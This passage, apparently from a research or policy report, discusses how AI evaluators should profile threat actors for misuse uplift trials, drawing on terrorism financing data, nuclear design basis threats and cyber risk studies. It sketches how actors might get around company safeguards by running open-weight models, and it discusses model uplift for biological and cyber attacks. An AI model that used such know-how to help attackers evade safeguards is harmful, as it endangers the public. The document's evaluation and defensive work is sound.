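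Zhang describes these tiers as only "roughly cumulative". For example, a programmer may build an elaborate automated workflow on a company's paid service (S3) without having run a model on their own hardware (S2). Anyone who reads "S3" as including every lower tier will assume that this programmer can work without a company monitoring them. A profile should therefore state separately whether the actor uses a company's service or has their own copy of a model.

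Group size causes a smaller problem, because groups of exactly 4, 12, 30 or 100 people fit two tiers. Size can also conflict with structure. Fifty volunteers with no central command are numerous enough for C4 but may be organised more like C2. Structure should probably determine the tier, since Zhang builds the scale by adding one structural feature at each step (leadership, then specialised roles, then central command, then institutional memory). He drew the structures largely from a study that classified 254 cases in the Global Terrorism Database.

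It is easy to count the same resources twice, as both infrastructure and financial capacity. Zhang defines infrastructure as what the actor controls now and financial capacity as what the actor could still acquire. If a group has spent $200,000 of its $300,000 on computers, the computers count as infrastructure and only the remaining $100,000 counts as financial capacity.

### What attacks have cost and how long they took

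Zhang based the money and time tiers on real attacks. His main source on money is Oftedal's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), which uses court documents and media reports to examine 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. For time, he used the American Terrorism Study, which covers cases from 1980 to 2016, and the security company Mandiant's figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects them. Dollar amounts in the table are in 2026 prices.

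| Tier | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Under $1,000 | The stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010, at most about $75 |
| F2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted German train bombings of 2006. Nearly all of the 40 European plots fall in F1 or F2 |
| F3 | $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks, about $900,000 |
| F4 | $1 million to $10 million | The operations of the Conti ransomware group |
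| F5 | Over $10 million | The sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, about $69 million |
| T1 | Under 24 hours | About 5% of terrorism cases |
| T2 | 1 day to 1 week | 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less (T1 and T2 together) |
| T3 | 1 week to 1 month | 20% of intrusions. A quarter of terrorism cases took 20 days or less |
| T4 | 1 to 6 months | 27% of intrusions. Half of terrorism cases took 95 days or less |
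| T5 | Over 6 months | About 12% of intrusions. A quarter of terrorism cases took 286 days or more |

Terrorist attacks have mostly been cheap. Three quarters of the plots Oftedal studied cost less than $10,000, according to the summary from FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute that published the study. IEMed's *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018) puts the Madrid bombings of 2004 at $10,000 and the London bombings of 2005 at about $14,000. An evaluator who assumes a dangerous actor must be rich therefore ignores most past attacks.

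But it mostly records conventional attacks, so it is of little use for estimating the price of a biological or chemical weapon. Aum Shinrikyo's programme cost nearly 7,000 times as much as a $10,000 plot. It is also the only attack Zhang uses to support F5, a tier he calls preliminary.

Financial capacity means what an actor could spend, but the evidence shows what attackers did spend. Oftedal found that 90 per cent of the cells had some activity that brought in income and that half financed themselves entirely, most commonly from salaries and savings. Such cells could often raise more if a plot required it. Four people who each saved $500 a month would have $24,000 after a year. For a biological profile, an evaluator should therefore estimate what such a group could raise instead of using the cost of a bombing.

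Money may also matter more than it used to, because an actor can spend it directly on AI. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could use more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

### Reading the time tiers

The planning data come from only 272 of the 1,360 cases in the American study, because the rest had no usable dates. The dated cases may not be typical, since investigators might find it easier to reconstruct a long plot that left receipts and messages than one improvised in an afternoon.

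Zhang also misstates the interquartile range, the span that contains the middle half of the cases. He gives it as 20 to about 95 days, but by his own quartiles it is about 20 to 285 days, and 95 days is roughly the median. Someone who relied on the shorter range would think that only a quarter of plots took more than three months, when about half did.

Six months falls between 95 and 285 days, so between a quarter and a half of these plots belong in T5. T5 covers both a seven-month plot and a seven-year state programme, while the first week is split into two tiers. Zhang divides the short end more finely because AI may shorten the time an attack takes. For biological weapons, though, dividing T5 would be more useful.

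Mandiant's figures instead measure dwell time, the period between an intruder getting in and somebody noticing, which leaves out preparation. A short dwell time may reflect an alert defender as much as a hurried attacker. Someone who prepares for three months and is caught 14 days after getting in, the median dwell time for 2025, belongs in T4, although the dwell time alone would suggest T3. Zhang accepts that the two sources cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

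Even accurate dates would not show how many hours people work. Suppose a lone researcher spends 12 hours a week on a plot for four months, while five criminals work full time on another for one week. The researcher is at T4 and the criminals are at T2, yet each plot takes about 200 hours of labour. A profile should therefore give hours as well as duration. Duration still matters because some delays, such as a three-week delivery, can't be shortened by adding people.

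### Written and tacit knowledge

A laboratory technician can read in a protocol that two liquids should be mixed gently, but learns how gently by doing it, often next to someone who already knows. This is tacit knowledge, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on. Zhang uses three forms of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic knowledge is physical skill. Communal knowledge is what people absorb by working in a community, such as a sense of which results to distrust.

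Knowledge needs its own scale because a group with money and equipment may still lack it. A wealthy group can buy a laboratory and every relevant paper and still fail at a step that an experienced technician finds routine. According to Zhang, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. It divides people into novices with a general education, sub-experts with advanced theory but no practical experience of developing weapons, and experts who have both. Someone with a doctorate in microbiology can therefore be a sub-expert on this scale while being an expert in their profession. A profile has to name the field as well as the level, since a skilled chemist may be close to a novice in virology.

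Language models readily supply explicit knowledge, but it is less clear how much tacit knowledge they supply. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI tested its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models tested came within five points of an estimate of human expert performance. The most capable models are now well ahead of those tested.

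The test can't show that the tacit barrier has nearly gone, because any question a model can answer in text covers know-how that somebody can put into words. The score is good evidence about what Collins calls weak tacit knowledge, but poor evidence about whether a novice could carry out by hand what the model described. An evaluator who writes "lacks tacit knowledge" in a profile should therefore specify whether the person lacks unwritten tips, manual practice or experienced colleagues.

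Zhang considers both explicit and tacit knowledge in each tier, but he puts them on one scale, as if they rose together. A technician with no degree and 20 years in the laboratory can carry out and troubleshoot procedures, which suggests P4, but may be unable to plan a project, which P3 requires. A computational biologist who has never done laboratory work can plan the project but not carry it out. Giving both of them P3 would hide the main difference between them. It would be better to record what a person has studied and what they have done in practice on separate lines.

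### Two example profiles

The first of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. This person has pursued the plan for several months, with limited money and little experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces. Zhang codes the profile as S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4.

Working alone is C1, a university laboratory is one of Zhang's examples of I2, and several months is T4. But the S2 code for technical sophistication contradicts the description, because S2 is for people who run and control their own models, and someone who knows only consumer interfaces belongs in S1. The error matters because a person at S2 can download a model and use it where no company can refuse a request or close an account, while the same researcher at S1 has to get past the company's safeguards.

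Two more of the researcher's codes are debatable. Graduate training in microbiology normally includes running experiments and fixing them when they fail, which sounds like P4. P3 is more defensible if the relevant domain is weapons development rather than microbiology in general. F1 means less than $1,000, but someone with "limited financial resources" might be able to save more than that over several months. Zhang's scheme allows ranges, so F1–F2 would have been safer.

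The other example is a criminal group of five people who want money. They have an informal leader, commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure, moderate funds and a short time horizon. They have "intermediate" fluency with AI and limited knowledge of their targets. The group's codes are S3, P2, C2, I3, F3 and T2.

C2 and F3 fit this description, and T2 is plausible, although "short" could also mean two or three weeks. I3 doesn't fit, because Zhang reserves it for infrastructure that the actor owns and controls. His test is whether an intermediary could take the infrastructure away, and a company that rents out servers could, which suggests I2. If anyone with a credit card could rent the same servers, I1 would also be defensible, because Zhang includes commercially available computing power in that tier.

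The group's AI skill level is also doubtful, because Zhang calls S2 "Intermediate" and S3 "Advanced". P2 raises a different problem, because the attribute covers knowledge of a whole field, here offensive hacking, but the description mentions only ignorance of particular targets. An excellent hacker may know nothing about a hospital's network before attacking it. Coding the group as P2 on that basis would suggest that it needs to learn hacking, when it might only need to research its targets.

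The examples still show why separate attributes are useful. As Zhang points out, someone could call both actors "moderately capable", although the researcher has knowledge but little money and the group has money but less knowledge. The two actors would need different tests. The problem is the codes, which would give someone who saw nothing else a partly wrong picture of both actors.

### Whether two raters would agree

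A reader with the definitions at hand can dispute several of Zhang's codes, even though Zhang knows the scheme better than anyone. Two people new to the scheme would probably disagree more often. Zhang reports no test of agreement between raters, in which several people code the same descriptions independently and compare the results.

Instead, he assessed the scheme himself against 13 published conditions for a good taxonomy. He concluded, for example, that tiers within an attribute don't overlap, although the group sizes do. Such a review can reveal gaps and duplicates, but not whether different people would apply the scheme the same way.

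Zhang argues for standardisation, but the research he cites suggests that a shared list of attributes might remove only some of the disagreement between evaluators. The research covered six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance, whose ratings correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71. The agencies' choice of different attributes accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence. A shared list should help with that part, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the other 62 per cent, which had other causes.

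Testing whether evaluators agree would take little effort. Two evaluators could each code ten written descriptions on all six attributes, which gives 60 pairs of codes. If 45 pairs matched, agreement would be 75 per cent. Some of those matches would be luck, since two people choosing at random among five tiers would agree about 20 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it would be (0.75 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A full calculation would estimate chance agreement from how often each evaluator used each tier.

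Evaluators should report rater agreement separately for each attribute, because an average could hide the disagreements that matter. Confusing F1 with F2 might change a budget by a few hundred dollars, while confusing S1 with S2 changes whether the actor faces a company's safeguards at all. Where raters keep disagreeing, the scheme's designers can rewrite the tier or add an example on each side of the boundary.

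Until someone runs such a test, evaluators should publish the written description next to the codes and state which prevails if they conflict. RAND already has such a rule for its levels. Each level's title is only an intuitive example, and the full definition overrides it.

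## Choosing how narrow or broad to be

An evaluator who can describe an attacker's individual attributes still has to decide how many people the description should cover. A novice could reasonably be defined as "a biology graduate with a year of laboratory work, three months and $15,000", which describes a small group, or as "anyone without a doctorate in a life science", which describes almost everybody. These definitions lead to different tests.

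Other evaluators can interpret and repeat a result based on the narrow definition, because they can recruit the same kind of graduate and should find a similar baseline. But they can learn little from it about three graduates who work together, or about someone who has never been in a laboratory. The broad definition includes all of these people, but they have no common baseline, so the result depends on which of them the evaluators happen to recruit.

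Suppose two teams test the same model on "non-experts". School leavers get 5 per cent of the steps right without the model and 15 per cent with it, while biology graduates go from 35 to 65 per cent. One team recruits four school leavers for every graduate and measures an uplift of 14 percentage points from a baseline of 11 per cent. The other recruits four graduates for every school leaver and measures an uplift of 26 points from a baseline of 29 per cent. Both teams have followed the definition, but neither average matches the uplift for either group, which was 10 points for school leavers and 30 for graduates.

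The teams could report the two groups separately, but that amounts to using two narrow definitions, and each needs enough participants. If a team divides 100 people among five groups, each group has only 10 people with the model and 10 without. Even if four of the ten people with the model succeed and only one of the ten without it does, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 30 per cent of the time.

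Having many groups also tempts evaluators to report whichever result is most convenient. A team that compares five groups and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. As a remedy, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests that evaluators fill in the actor profile before they run the test, just as researchers in medicine and economics often commit to a plan of analysis before they see the data.

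Evaluators could not fill in and test every profile. Five of Zhang's attributes have five tiers and one has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles. Testing one a week would take 240 years. Many combinations are far-fetched, such as one person with under $1,000 who runs their own large facilities, but discarding 99 per cent of them would still leave 125.

A definition can be narrow in some attributes and broad in others, so evaluators should be strict only about the attributes that affect the outcome. For example, whether a participant has $500 or $50,000 hardly matters in a written test that takes an afternoon, because there is nothing to buy, but it could determine the result of a three-month laboratory study.

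Evaluators can't always tell in advance which attributes will affect the results. Zhang cites a warning from RAND's work on AI and biology that even small differences in participants' expertise, resources and working conditions can have large and unexpected effects. A pilot study can help if it changes one attribute, such as the time allowed, and keeps the others the same.

### How much each class of actor adds

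To choose between profiles, an evaluator needs a rough idea of how much extra harm each class of actor would cause with the model. That depends on how many people try as well as on how much the model helps each of them. For a given period, such as a year:

**added harm = sum over actor classes of [attempts × (success with the model − success without it) × harm per success]**

"Success" is the probability that one attempt causes the harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same factors for their estimates. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack.

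The figures in the following example are invented, and every success does the same amount of harm.

| Actor class | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Trained individuals | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Expert team | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Trained individuals account for 82 per cent of the 1.22 successes a year that the model adds, although they are neither the most numerous class nor the most capable. The expert team is the most dangerous class without the model, causing 0.9 of the 1.4 successes expected each year, but it contributes least to the increase.

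A test of any one class would miss some of the added harm. If evaluators tested only the expert team, the model would raise the success rate by 2 percentage points, and they might conclude that it hardly matters. They probably wouldn't even detect the rise, because they would need about 3,200 teams with the model and 3,200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If they tested only novices, a trial in which 200 people used the model would have about an 82 per cent chance of recording no successes. A trial of trained individuals would need only about 140 people in each arm and would pick up most of the added harm, but it would miss the novices.

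The ranking is fragile. If novices made 2,000 attempts a year instead of 200, they would add 2.0 successes and overtake the trained individuals. The two classes would tie if novices made 1,000 attempts, or if they still made 200 but succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, a difference that no affordable trial could measure reliably. If the expert team could cause 100 times as much harm per success as anyone else, its 0.02 added successes would count as 2.0 and it would rank first.

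The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try, but people who once thought a plot hopeless might attempt it with the model's help. In that case, the evaluator should multiply attempts by success rate with the model and without it, then subtract the second result from the first. If the model raised the trained individuals' attempts from 10 to 15, it would add 15 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.05 = 1.75 successes instead of 1.0. For novices, who never succeed unaided in this example, only the number of attempts with the model matters.

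Attempts are probably the hardest part to estimate, since they depend on motive and opportunity as well as ability. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But a tenfold error in the number of attempts still produces a tenfold error in the formula's answer.

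An evaluator therefore shouldn't publish "1.22 added successes a year" as a finding. The calculation is more useful for identifying which classes could plausibly matter most and which could not under any reasonable assumptions.

### Testing only the strongest actor

Evaluators could try to avoid choosing how narrowly to define threat actors by testing only the most capable one. If a team of experts fails even with the model's help, people with less skill and money should fail too, so one trial would cover every actor.

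This argument holds only if the tested team is at least as strong as everyone else in every respect that matters, and few actors are. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and time. If a well-funded team of experts fails after three months, that doesn't show that this cell would fail after two years. A more skilled person also doesn't always get more out of a model. An expert who distrusts and ignores correct advice could do worse than a novice who follows it.

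Enough expert teams also have to fail to justify the conclusion. Suppose 20 teams try and none succeeds. If each team had a 10 per cent chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 12 per cent of the time, so the trial can't rule out a 10 per cent chance for experts, let alone the 0.1 per cent chance that made novices matter in the invented example. The argument is stronger if the experts fail at an essential stage for a reason evaluators understand, such as lacking a material that the model can't supply and nobody else can get.

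If the experts succeed, the shortcut gives almost no information, because they might have succeeded without the model. Even with a comparison group, their high baseline would leave little room for improvement. The largest uplift may be among people with intermediate skill, who know enough to use the model's help but still need it.

That pattern is plausible, but it isn't a general rule. Murray and colleagues modelled attackers from amateurs to the most capable states and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more. Their results are estimates, not measurements of real attackers, and the AI systems they considered are now old. Even so, the results are a reason not to use the weakest or strongest attackers to represent all the others.

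Testing the strongest actor works best as a first step. If that actor clearly fails, evaluators may be able to stop there. Otherwise, they have to test the others. Developers of the most capable models will probably be able to stop less often, given that Anthropic has already said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors.

### How nuclear regulators choose an adversary

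Nuclear regulators face a similar choice. A power station cannot prepare for every conceivable attack, so regulators must decide which attackers it has to be able to defeat. The official description of those attackers is called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979.

*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), advises governments to put one authority in charge of defining threats. Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers. Companies that run nuclear sites can comment, including on the cost of a proposal, but the lead authority makes the final decision.

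The IAEA lists 20 attributes to consider for each attacker, including motivation, group size, weapons, funding, computer skills, willingness to die and help from insiders. The authorities then discard attackers who could not cause unacceptable consequences or have no wish to, and group the rest into types. They adjust the descriptions to reflect policy, such as how cautious the country wants to be, and finally adapt them to particular sites.

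Several of the IAEA's rules for this process would transfer well to AI:

- The authorities should not discard an attacker because existing security measures would stop them. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent mistake would be to leave out novices because the model usually refuses their requests, when the refusals are among the things that need testing.
- They should be careful about discarding a highly capable attacker only because that attacker seems to lack a motive.
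- They should not build an attacker out of the most extreme attributes of several different ones. The combination has to be one that could really occur.
- They should write down why they excluded anyone, and reconsider if new information undermines the reason.

The third rule is to avoid covering everybody with a single profile that combines a state's money, a virologist's knowledge and a lone fanatic's willingness to die. Such a person may not exist, in which case evaluators would have nobody to recruit and no realistic baseline.

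### What the American rule specifies

The current American text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, the opening section of the rules on protecting nuclear plants and materials. It describes well-trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to target. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles on land or water, and help from an insider. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and threats from their own staff. A plant has to be able to defend itself whether the attackers come as a single group through one entrance, several groups through several entrances, or separate individuals.

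The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the rule after the attacks of September 11, 2001, replaced the phrases "several persons" and "small group" with this list of formations because the phrases were highly subjective. The list is also useful because a defence that can beat one large group may fail against several small ones, and vice versa, so no single formation is always the hardest to defeat. AI evaluators face the same problem when they test only the strongest actor.

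The public text still doesn't specify how many attackers there are. The NRC keeps that number, along with details of weapons and explosives, in separate documents restricted to people with clearance and a need to know. It can update those documents without changing the rule, as long as the new details stay within the rule's scope. AI developers could similarly put a broad, lasting description of the actor in the safety policy and exact numbers in the test plan, though they have less reason than the NRC to keep those numbers secret.

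Even counting past attackers requires deciding how to define an attack. Some members of the public told the NRC that plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The NRC replied that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would mean four groups of about five people. The FBI, however, counted one act of terrorism by four coordinated teams. To settle on a number, the NRC analysed the size of the groups behind hundreds of attacks, including the rare very large ones.

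### Threats beyond the design basis

The NRC defines the design basis threat as the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, rather than the worst possible one. For example, it leaves out attacks from the air, on the grounds that stopping them takes military weapons and is the job of the armed forces and aviation authorities. This exclusion was by far the most disputed part of the rule. About 820 of the 919 comments the NRC received asked it to consider steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft.

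Although the NRC rejected the barriers, it ordered plants in 2002 to plan for an aircraft strike and later inspected their measures for limiting the damage. The IAEA takes the same general approach. The state is mainly responsible for attackers beyond the design basis and has to include them in its plans, though the company that runs the site may have to help.

Some critics suspected that the word "reasonably" was meant to let cost determine the level of protection. The NRC denied this and pointed out that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. Whatever the motive, the definition has a weakness because it depends partly on what the defender can manage, so it describes the limit of a guard force's duty as much as the danger itself.

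A developer that copied this idea and defined the threat actor as the strongest one its safeguards could reasonably stop would pass its own test almost automatically. The American rule is easier to defend because an independent regulator writes it and other public bodies have accepted responsibility for what it leaves out. An AI developer usually writes its own definition, and if it excludes state programmes from its tests, no other public body takes responsibility for them by default.

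The comparison also fails for uplift trials because a test of a plant's defences measures only whether they defeat the attackers, whatever the attackers' baseline. An uplift trial measures improvement over a baseline, and the invented example shows that this gain can be tiny for the strongest actor and large for a weaker one. The design basis threat is therefore a better guide for red-teaming than for uplift trials.

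Nuclear plants also have known locations and a limited number of ways in. A general-purpose model can help with many kinds of harm against many targets, so defining one adversary is unlikely to be enough.

### When a looser description is enough

For less dangerous radioactive materials and sites, many governments use what the IAEA calls a representative threat statement instead of a design basis threat. The process for writing one is similar but less rigorous, may involve fewer organisations, and doesn't tailor the description of the attacker to a particular site. The regulator can use the statement to write fixed security rules, which companies follow without seeing the threat information.

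The main advantage of a broad definition is that it takes less work. A design basis threat requires the regulator to have staff who can write a detailed description of the attacker, and the company to have staff who can design a defence around it. The extra work gives more confidence that the protection is sufficient, which matters most where an attack would be catastrophic.

AI developers could divide their effort the same way, with a full profile for weapons that might kill thousands and a few lines for minor fraud. But they should note that the IAEA recommends considering a full design basis threat even for less dangerous material if somebody is known to intend an attack, if a highly capable group has unknown intentions, or if the information is too poor to judge. The last exception suggests that developers who know little about a threat should put more work into defining it, rather than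 leave the definition vague.

### How one study reduced the possibilities to nine

Murray and colleagues had even more possibilities to consider because they had to choose targets and attack methods as well as attackers. They wanted to estimate how AI changes the economic damage from cyberattacks, and each estimate needed its own detailed model.

They started with five dimensions: the attacker, the target, the method, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They then dropped defences, which the target largely determines, and intent, which the attacker and method together largely determine. For attackers, they used RAND's five operational capacity levels. They sorted targets into four groups, including critical infrastructure and organisations with money or valuable data. Even with only six methods of attack, this would give 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations.

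To shorten the list, they preferred kinds of attack that have been common. They removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and cases where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the choice over several rounds, which left nine scenarios.

| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft; breaking into networks to obtain access |
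| OC3 | Overloading a service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

The pairs of small and large targets are useful because they keep the attacker and the method the same, so a difference in the results can show whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger, better-defended victims. An evaluator of biological risks could build a similar pair from two actors who differ only in laboratory experience.

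It also makes sense to vary the level of detail. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and split some stages further. They don't do this where nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as is often true of states, because the extra detail would be speculation. A precise profile of a state programme may likewise be worse than a rough one if the precision comes from guesses.

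The study's selection rules excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, because amateurs generally can't carry them out. But people who can't do this without AI are the ones a capable model might newly enable. In the final list, only OC4 attackers sabotage infrastructure, so the study can't show whether AI would let OC2 or OC3 attackers do it.

Murray and colleagues estimate that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This doesn't mean that AI increases the risk in seven ninths of all cyberattacks, because they had used the rule about expected uplift to leave out scenarios where they expected no meaningful increase.

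The figures are also tentative, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario and language models acting as experts estimated it in the others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their selection method is more useful than the numbers, especially because they explain it well enough for others to see what it leaves out.

### Choosing a small set of profiles

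The nuclear rules and the nine scenarios suggest a procedure that an evaluator could complete before recruiting anyone.

1. **State the harm and the decision.** "Should we release this model without extra biological safeguards?" calls for different actors from "Will these safeguards hold?"
2. **List the classes of actor in a line each.** Include people who cannot cause the harm today, and don't remove anyone because the safeguards would stop them.
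3. **Estimate a range for each part of the formula.** A low and a high figure are enough. Note which ones are guesses.
4. **Keep every class that could come first.** Merge classes only if they have similar baselines and need similar help from the model.
5. **Turn each remaining class into one realistic profile.** Be exact about the attributes that could change the result. If one of them is especially uncertain, write a second profile that differs only in that attribute.
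6. **Record what the set leaves out.** Give the reason, the evidence that would change the decision, and who is dealing with the excluded actors in the meantime.

Suppose the evaluators in the invented example think novices make between 50 and 2,000 attempts a year, trained individuals between 5 and 20, and expert teams one or two. With the same success rates, novices add between 0.05 and 2.0 successes, trained individuals between 0.5 and 2.0, and expert teams between 0.02 and 0.04. Either novices or trained individuals could rank first, so the evaluators would keep both. Expert teams could rank first only if each of their successes did at least 12.5 times as much harm as anyone else's.

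One of the two remaining classes may cost more to test than the other. With 300 participants, the evaluators could run the trial of trained individuals, which needs about 280, but the other 20 people would be far too few to detect a 0.1 per cent success rate among novices. The money would be better spent on a smaller study of the stage at which novices usually fail, although it couldn't show that they would complete the rest.

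The record of exclusions might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | What would change the decision | Who covers it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | They nearly always succeed without the model | Signs that the model lets them cause much greater harm or make many more attempts | A government agency that has agreed to assess them |
| Groups of novices | Too few participants to test groups as well as individuals | A pilot in which groups do much better than individuals | Nobody |
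| Trained individuals with years to spend | The trial lasts three months | Participants still improving when the trial ends | Nobody |

"Nobody" is an uncomfortable entry, but it is better than a blank because whoever decides on the release can see which risks they are accepting without a test. The evaluators should also set a date to review the table. The IAEA, for example, suggests reviewing nuclear threat statements every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something important changes. AI developers release new models more often than that, so they should check the table before each major release, starting with the success rates that a better model is most likely to have changed.

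## Deciding what to say about motive

The number of attempts is the least certain part of the formula for added harm, and it depends largely on what people want. An actor profile could include a line about motive. Zhang's six attributes leave it out, while the IAEA includes it among its 20.

### What motive changes

An actor's motive determines which harm they want to cause. A ransomware gang wants a hospital to pay, so it has a reason to keep the hospital's data recoverable. Someone with a grudge against the hospital might delete everything. Both might ask a model for the same help with breaking in, but they would want different help afterwards.

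Motive also affects how long someone keeps trying. Suppose an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time without a model and 10 per cent of the time with it. For someone who gives up after one failure, the model adds 5 percentage points. Someone willing to try ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding without the model and 65 per cent with it, so the model adds 25 points. This assumes the attempts are independent, and people who learn from failure would do better.

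The risk of capture matters too. If half of all failures end in arrest, the same persistent person succeeds about 10 per cent of the time without the model and 18 per cent with it. A profile should therefore state separately how often the actor is willing to try and how often they are likely to get the chance.

Fear of the consequences may also stop people from trying. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) profiles actors who might secretly tamper with an AI system, and lists both their motivation and the "consequences if caught". A state risks retaliation, an employee risks prosecution, and a foreign terrorist organisation risks a response that could end its operations. Banerjee and Aarne still consider states the most likely attackers, because states have strong strategic reasons and ample resources.

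Banerjee and Aarne leave out cybercriminals because they think tampering is less profitable than ransomware or theft, which is a guess. They acknowledge that a criminal could bias a model that investors rely on and then bet on the price movements, but they think this is too difficult for the money. If it became easier, their reason for leaving criminals out would no longer hold, even if the criminals' skills and aims stayed the same.

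A user's motive does not change what the model can do. A model that can find a flaw in a program can find it for a spy, a thief or the program's owner. The motive a user reveals may affect which requests the model refuses, but measuring that takes a different kind of test.

### Whether to include it

The main reason to leave motive out is that it is hard to observe. Evaluators can check whether a participant has a biology degree, but they can't check what a future attacker will want, and some attackers have several motives at once. Motive is also unnecessary for capability tests, because two people with the same skills, money and plan need the same help, whatever their reasons.

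A risk estimate depends on motive even when the threat actor profile leaves it out. An evaluator who writes "200 attempts a year" has made an assumption about how many people want to cause the harm and how determined they are. Nobody can check that assumption unless the profile states it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a similar point about cybersecurity in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the consequences. A capability benchmark identifies the hazard but only partly estimates how often it will occur, and it doesn't estimate the consequences.

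Evaluators can leave motive out of the capability test and include it in the estimate of likelihood, where it is most useful as a description of behaviour. For example, "wants at least 100 deaths, will spend two years, will try again after a failure and doesn't expect to survive" contains four assumptions, and an evaluator can change each one to see how much the estimate moves. "Ideologically motivated" tells an evaluator very little. If there is no evidence about motive, it is better to record it as "unknown" than to make one up.

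### Who would use AI at all

Someone who wants to cause harm may still not bother with AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, at Cisco, propose four factors that make attackers more likely to adopt it. The table adds a question an evaluator could ask about each.

| Factor | Who it attracts | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Actors who want money | Does the model replace work the actor now pays for? |
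| Larger scale | Actors who want money, and those with political or ideological aims | Can one operator attack many more targets at once? |
| Ease of use | Opportunists with little experience | Can they use it without specialist knowledge? |
| Evading defences | Anyone who has to get past filters or detection | Is the attack at least as hard to detect as before? |

Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, seems to meet all four conditions. A language model can write the messages cheaply, in bulk, for anybody, and without the mistakes that might alert a spam filter. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no surge in attacks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then fall sharply, and it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that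 gave away domain names.

One explanation is that writing emails was never the bottleneck. Another comes from the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes measures something those scammers don't want.

The figures don't show that phishers ignored AI, though. A gang could have replaced its human writers with a chatbot without sending more messages. The data also cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The example is better evidence that the four factors can't predict the number of attacks than it is that adoption was low.

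Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models, now long out of date, on 100 questions that a hacker might ask an assistant in the middle of an attack. The models answered at least 90 per cent of them, and between 33 and 55 per cent of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques but didn't let attackers reach many more targets or enable complete novices to carry out an attack. That judgement doesn't apply to current models, which can do far more of the work themselves.

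Critics could reply that nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list is probably incomplete but argue that researchers have to set priorities somehow. The phishing case shows why capability alone is a poor guide to behaviour, but also why an evaluator shouldn't skip a capability test just because adoption looks unlikely.

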